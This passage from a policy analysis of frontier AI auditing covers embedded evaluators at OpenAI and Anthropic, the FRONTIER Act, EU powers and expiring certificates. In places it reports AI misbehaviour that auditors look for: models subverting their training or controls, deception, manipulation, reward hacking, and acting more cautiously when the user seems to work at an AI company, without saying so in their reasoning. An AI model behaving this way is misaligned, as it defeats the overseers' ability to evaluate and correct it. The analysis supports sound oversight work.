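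Working alongside employees can make auditors less independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warns that those who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating individual auditors while keeping the same audit organisation would limit this, but some of what the auditors had learnt would be lost.

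Using an employee's account may even change what the auditor sees. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An evaluator who tests a model from inside the company might therefore get more cautious answers than other users would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's identity, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

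### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September 2026. In November the company announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and the work they will do, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than the pledge.

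Each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. The team will examine training, tests and the models' use inside the company, and check whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such attempts. The agreement lets Apollo publicly describe the conditions it worked under and what it couldn't do. Readers can then judge how much weight to give a clean result, which depends on the detection rate.

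Transluce will instead assess OpenAI's own tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure used to train it. This review addresses honest error as well as bluffing, since even an auditor who is certain that the developer is sincere needs to know how well the developer's tests detect unsafe models.

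The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The pilot makes it harder for OpenAI to bluff about its model in the areas assessors examine. Four organisations using different methods could also miss less than one working alone. Bluffing about conduct is easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI knows what each assessor will examine and when most of the work is due to end. A developer can easily behave well for six weeks, and one that wanted to cut corners could do so outside the agreed scope. Giving assessors ongoing access, or a right to return without notice, would remove much of that advantage.

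### What the federal bill would add

The FRONTIER Act would create the most demanding system of the American proposals, but it is still a bill. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsors from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill would create a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". If it passed in that form, it might displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

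The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set audit requirements for two tiers of developer. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether that framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. The yearly audit would therefore address bluffs about conduct, while the second tier would also cover whether the models' risks are acceptable. Both tiers would include models that the company used only internally.

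In the upper tier, the licensed organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavourable one. If the organisation decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to notify both. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier result. If they ordered these at random, the assessments would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill leaves the decision to officials.

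Developers would still choose and pay their auditors. The bill forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and bars either side from having a financial stake in the other. But a disappointed developer could hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor could still profit from leniency. Certification did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, so licensing alone is unlikely to be enough.

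Under the bill, a licensed organisation could forfeit its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have unacceptable risks, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a strong reason to put any suspected fault in writing. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That protection would keep one large claim from bankrupting a small auditor, but it leaves losing the licence as nearly the only penalty for careless work.

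A developer that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. With a detection rate of 0.25, a 100-day violation would carry an expected fine of at most $25 million, far more than in Illinois. In the upper tier, the listed fines cover failures such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government about the response to a report, but not inadequate safety as such. In response to an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use, which would probably frighten a developer more than any of the fines.

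The bill also deals with developers that change auditors to escape their history. Firms in Liu's model profited from short records, but a developer that changed auditors would have to give the new one unredacted versions of everything it had published under the act, including earlier audit reports.

### The European Union's reserve powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", reduce that risk and report serious incidents. It does not require routine external audits. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks companies to use independent evaluators in many cases and to update their reports when their original argument for a model's safety no longer holds.

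The European Commission can also demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. At a detection rate of 0.25, that is enough to deter a breach worth $150 million. Experts appointed by the Commission have no reason to please the developer. How much these powers deter a developer from bluffing about its model depends on how often the Commission uses them, because no fine will deter a developer that never expects an evaluation.

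### The arrangements side by side

As the first column of the table shows, the clearest weakness is that only the European Commission can appoint someone the developer did not choose, and it is not required to.

| | Who chooses and pays | Access | Models used internally | Timing | Publication | After a bad finding | Does the record follow the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | No audit required | No auditor's access | Covered by the developer's own account | Continuing duties to disclose | Developer publishes its framework and reports | Fines for breaking the law | Published documents do |
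| Illinois law | Developer hires the auditor | Set by the act | Covered by the framework | Yearly from 2028 | Act sets rules for the results | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m | Yes, through yearly audits of the company |
| White House accord | Developer hires the auditor | For each company to agree | No stated requirement | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing | No stated requirement | Review by a board committee | No stated requirement |
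| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee | Close to an employee's | Yes | Ongoing | METR publishes; narrow redactions | Public criticism | Yes, while METR stays |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI chooses | On site, within an agreed scope | Yes, in Apollo's work | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Assessors publish; redactions and delays possible | Public criticism | Only if the pilot continues |
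| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developer hires; licence needed for the upper tier | All information reasonably necessary | Yes | Yearly, and every six months in the upper tier | Redacted reports within 30 days | Daily fines; emergency suspension | Yes, including earlier reports |
| EU AI Act | Developer, or experts the Commission appoints | Commission can demand it | Depends on the model's place in the market | Continuing duties; evaluations when the Commission decides | Mostly reports to the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restrictions | Partly, through reports on each model |

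For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, during the same month. Having one auditor apply the same process to several developers at once makes it harder for them to shop around for an auditor and gives the public a fairer comparison. However, the dates were fixed, and a developer could still decline to take part.

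### Assurance levels and findings that expire

A reader can't tell from two favourable verdicts alone that one audit was based on a few weeks of questions and the other on years of access. The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* would show the difference. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level two soon.

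Level one relies on the developer's word and gives little protection against either kind of bluff. At level two, a developer bluffing about its conduct would need several departments to tell the same story. Level three makes it harder to show the auditor a safe model while using an unsafe one elsewhere, or to behave well only during a visit. Level four is meant to expose a bluff about the model even when the developer controls the evidence.

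Until the upper two levels become feasible, audits have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and penalties. METR's stay at Anthropic had some features of level two and gave METR more access than that level provides, but only for one question.

An audit can also be accurate when the auditor signs it and misleading a few weeks later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Auditors would regularly review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would cover anything that changes daily.

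The earlier example of changing models suggests how large a change should end a certificate. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that a model is safe, and an update has a probability c of making it a fresh draw, with only a 0.3 chance of being safe. The belief falls to

0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c = 0.9 − 0.6c,

which stays at or above the threshold of 0.8 as long as c is no more than about 17%. A certificate that the developer only just earned, with a belief of 0.81 after eight clean audits, should lapse if c is above 2%. So the right rule depends on how strong the original evidence was, as well as on the size of the update.

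Small updates also add up. If each has a 2% chance of producing a fresh draw, a belief that starts at 0.9 falls below 0.8 at the tenth update. A developer that could decide which changes were "material" might therefore keep an old certificate for years by making many minor changes. The auditor needs its own record of every update and a rule that counts them together.

Certificates that lapse when the model changes address one kind of bluff, in which a developer uses an old model's good record to sell a new one. They don't address faults that the original audit missed. If applied carelessly, they could also discourage improvements, because a developer that fixes a flaw changes the model and might lose its certificate. A quick recheck of safety fixes would reduce that risk. The auditor's evidence about the company's conduct should not lapse with the model, or a developer could clear its record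 by releasing a new one.

### Disputes over trust, secrecy, cost and delay

Supporters of disclosure laws don't claim that disclosure is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to learn about a fast-moving technology without fixing the wrong rules in law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and asks for the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check it. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California government, and one works at Transluce, so they have inside knowledge but also a stake in the subject.

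According to the theory, trusting developers first is reasonable only if verification follows soon enough to affect what they do now. A strategic developer will meet the standard if it expects someone to discover violations soon. If verification remains only an ambition, the developer can publish a good framework and ignore it.

Developers have good reason to keep some information secret, since a rival could exploit a detailed account of their training methods. But Edwards says redaction will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

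Redaction, unlike restricted access, doesn't stop the auditor from detecting a breach, but it does stop readers from checking the auditor. Officials with full access could do so, and the FRONTIER Act would let them obtain the unredacted report. If they thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of AI security would review it within 30 days. The bill would also let developers impose precautions on auditors in the yearly audit, such as requiring them to read documents on the premises and take no copies.

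Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. An audit team of 50 people at $500,000 each, a deliberately high guess, would cost $25 million a year. A company that only just reached the bill's upper tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the audit would add less than 1%. At the lower tier's threshold, the same team would add 7.5%. Desai similarly argues that smaller firms might go without audits if the only ones available were too expensive. Requirements that grow with the size of the developer and the risk would help.

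A shortage of qualified people may limit audits more than a shortage of money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. Few people have that expertise, and AI companies want to hire them too.

The objection that audits delay releases is weaker while developers can release models without an audit. It would be stronger if the law required an audit before release, particularly if every update restarted the process. But when a developer can ask for an audit report to be published later, the public may read about a model that the company has already replaced.
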